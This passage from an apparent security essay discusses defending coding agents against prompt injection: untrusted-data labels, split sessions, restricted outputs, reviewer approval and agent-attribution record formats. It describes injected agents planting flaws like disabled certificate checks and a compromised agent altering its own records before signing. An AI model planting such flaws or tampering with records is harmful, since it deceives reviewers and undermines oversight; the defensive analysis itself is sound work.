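The untrusted label has to be rare to be useful to a reviewer. Let p be the share of patches with a planted flaw and m the share with the label. If every planted flaw is in a labelled patch, the share of labelled patches with such a flaw is p / m, so a labelled patch is 1 / m times as likely as the average patch to contain one. That is ten times as likely when a tenth of patches have the label, but only about 1.1 times when nine tenths do.

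#### Finer labels

Systems like FIDES apply the label less often by keeping untrusted data in variables. According to the survey, this reduces over-tainting while keeping a firm guarantee about where data can flow. Like the dual LLM pattern, this approach helps much less with repairs, where the agent has to understand the text.

A project could get part of the benefit by splitting the work between two sessions. One would read the documentation and write the function that fetches pages. The other would write the rest of the patch without seeing the documentation, so only the function would need the label. But the second session would have to treat the function as untrusted and work only from a description of it that someone had fixed in advance.

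Other methods try to estimate what actually influenced the result. The survey describes systems in which a language model inspects a record of the agent's session and judges where information went. This could give much narrower labels, but the model can be wrong, and it has to read the same hostile text.

The survey also lists methods based on running a program several times. In the certificate example, an agent would write the function several times with the page and several times without it, since two runs of a model can differ by chance. Software would then compare only the security settings. If the check tends to be off in one group and on in the other, the page is the likely reason. An agent that doesn't know the library may fail without the page, but the method seems worth trying for well-known libraries.

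#### Extra review for marked changes

A person can also examine a labelled change and declare it trustworthy. Today's coding agents already ask for approval, but based on the kind of action. The survey reports that they typically ask before running terminal commands, opening files outside the workspace or doing something destructive such as deleting a file. An ordinary edit inside the workspace is not on that list, even if the agent has read untrusted input.

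Asking for a security review helped in the 2022 experiment, but the request would soon lose its effect if it appeared on nearly every patch. A project could limit it to labelled changes in sensitive code. If 90% of patches had the label, 5% touched sensitive code, and the two were unrelated, 4.5% of patches would need the extra review. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the list of sensitive code, which a project can draw up without tracking provenance.

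The label is more valuable as information for the reviewer. If a patch turns off certificate checking and the record shows that the agent had just read a particular page, the reviewer can check whether that page recommended the change. The project can then deal with the page as well as the line of code.

After the merge, the project has to decide whether to keep the label. If it stays, the whole repository soon becomes untrusted, and every later session starts with the label U. If the reviewer's approval removes it, any flaw the reviewer missed becomes trusted source code that later agents may copy.

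#### Restricted outputs

A system can also limit what a model may return after reading untrusted text, for instance to one answer from a fixed list. If every answer on the list is acceptable, the system can safely remove the untrusted label, because a hostile page can only influence which of them the model returns. A list of three functions that all check certificates meets this condition, but a yes-or-no answer about whether to check certificates does not, because "no" would be unsafe.

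This reasoning needs no benchmark, but its usefulness depends on how much of a programming task fits such lists. The choice of a library function may fit, but the code that fixes a previously unseen bug does not, so the developers would have to go back to one of the other methods for that part.

### Records of which lines an agent wrote

A label helps a reviewer, or later an investigator, only if it stays with the patch. Git records which account made a commit, but ordinarily not which lines an agent wrote or in which session. Several published formats now add this information.

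Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is an open specification first released in January. A trace record lists the files in a change and, for each file, the ranges of lines that came from a conversation. It can classify the author of those lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and give the model's name and a link to the conversation. To investigate a flawed line, someone would use Git to find the commit that last changed it, look up the record for that commit, find the range that contains the line, and open the conversation.

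If the conversation log includes what the tools returned, the investigator can read the page as the agent received it, even if the outsider has changed it since. That would provide much of the evidence needed to confirm that an injected agent had planted a flaw. But the link to the log is optional, and a valid record can consist of little more than a file, a range of lines and the fact that an AI wrote them.

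The format has no dedicated fields for what the agent read or for a signature, though companies can add their own data. Cursor also leaves open where to store the records and how to keep them accurate when developers rewrite a project's history.

Other formats fill some of these gaps:

- *agentdiff*, an open-source tool, adds a signed record to each commit with the agent, the model, the exact lines and an excerpt from the prompt. An excerpt from the user's prompt would not normally include a web page that the agent opened later.
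- Birkholz and Heldt (2026), in *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations*, combine a list of who wrote what with a record of the session, including messages and tool use. This is the closest of these formats to a record of inputs, but it is a draft.
- TRACE, a Linux Foundation specification, uses security features of the processor to vouch for records of what an agent did. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* reports that the company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel and Microsoft, among others.

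As with build records, how far a signed record of an agent's work can be trusted depends on who controls the signing key. SLSA's L3 keeps the key out of reach of the build steps. A tool that records an agent's work on the developer's machine may run under the same account as the agent, so a compromised agent might be able to change the record before the tool signs it. Hardware-backed records should make such changes harder, but they cannot show which texts in a session led to a particular line of code.

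A project could connect these records to its releases. The in-toto format accepts new kinds of claim, so each commit could include a signed list of the outside pages and reports the agent had read. SLSA already describes policies that require evidence about both the source and the build before anyone accepts a package. A similar policy could require approval from a named security reviewer when the list is not empty and the patch touches sensitive code. In the certificate example, the evidence for the release would then include the documentation page, and the release would wait until the reviewer approved the change.

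Adoption is at an early stage. In April 2026, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* put the specification in the "Assess" category of the company's survey of new technology, meaning it is worth exploring, and reported early interest from teams that need to trace agents' changes. According to Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu*, the project's README lists Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, and Google's agent Jules. Classmethod also wrote software that produces the records from Claude Code, using commands that run automatically while the agent works.
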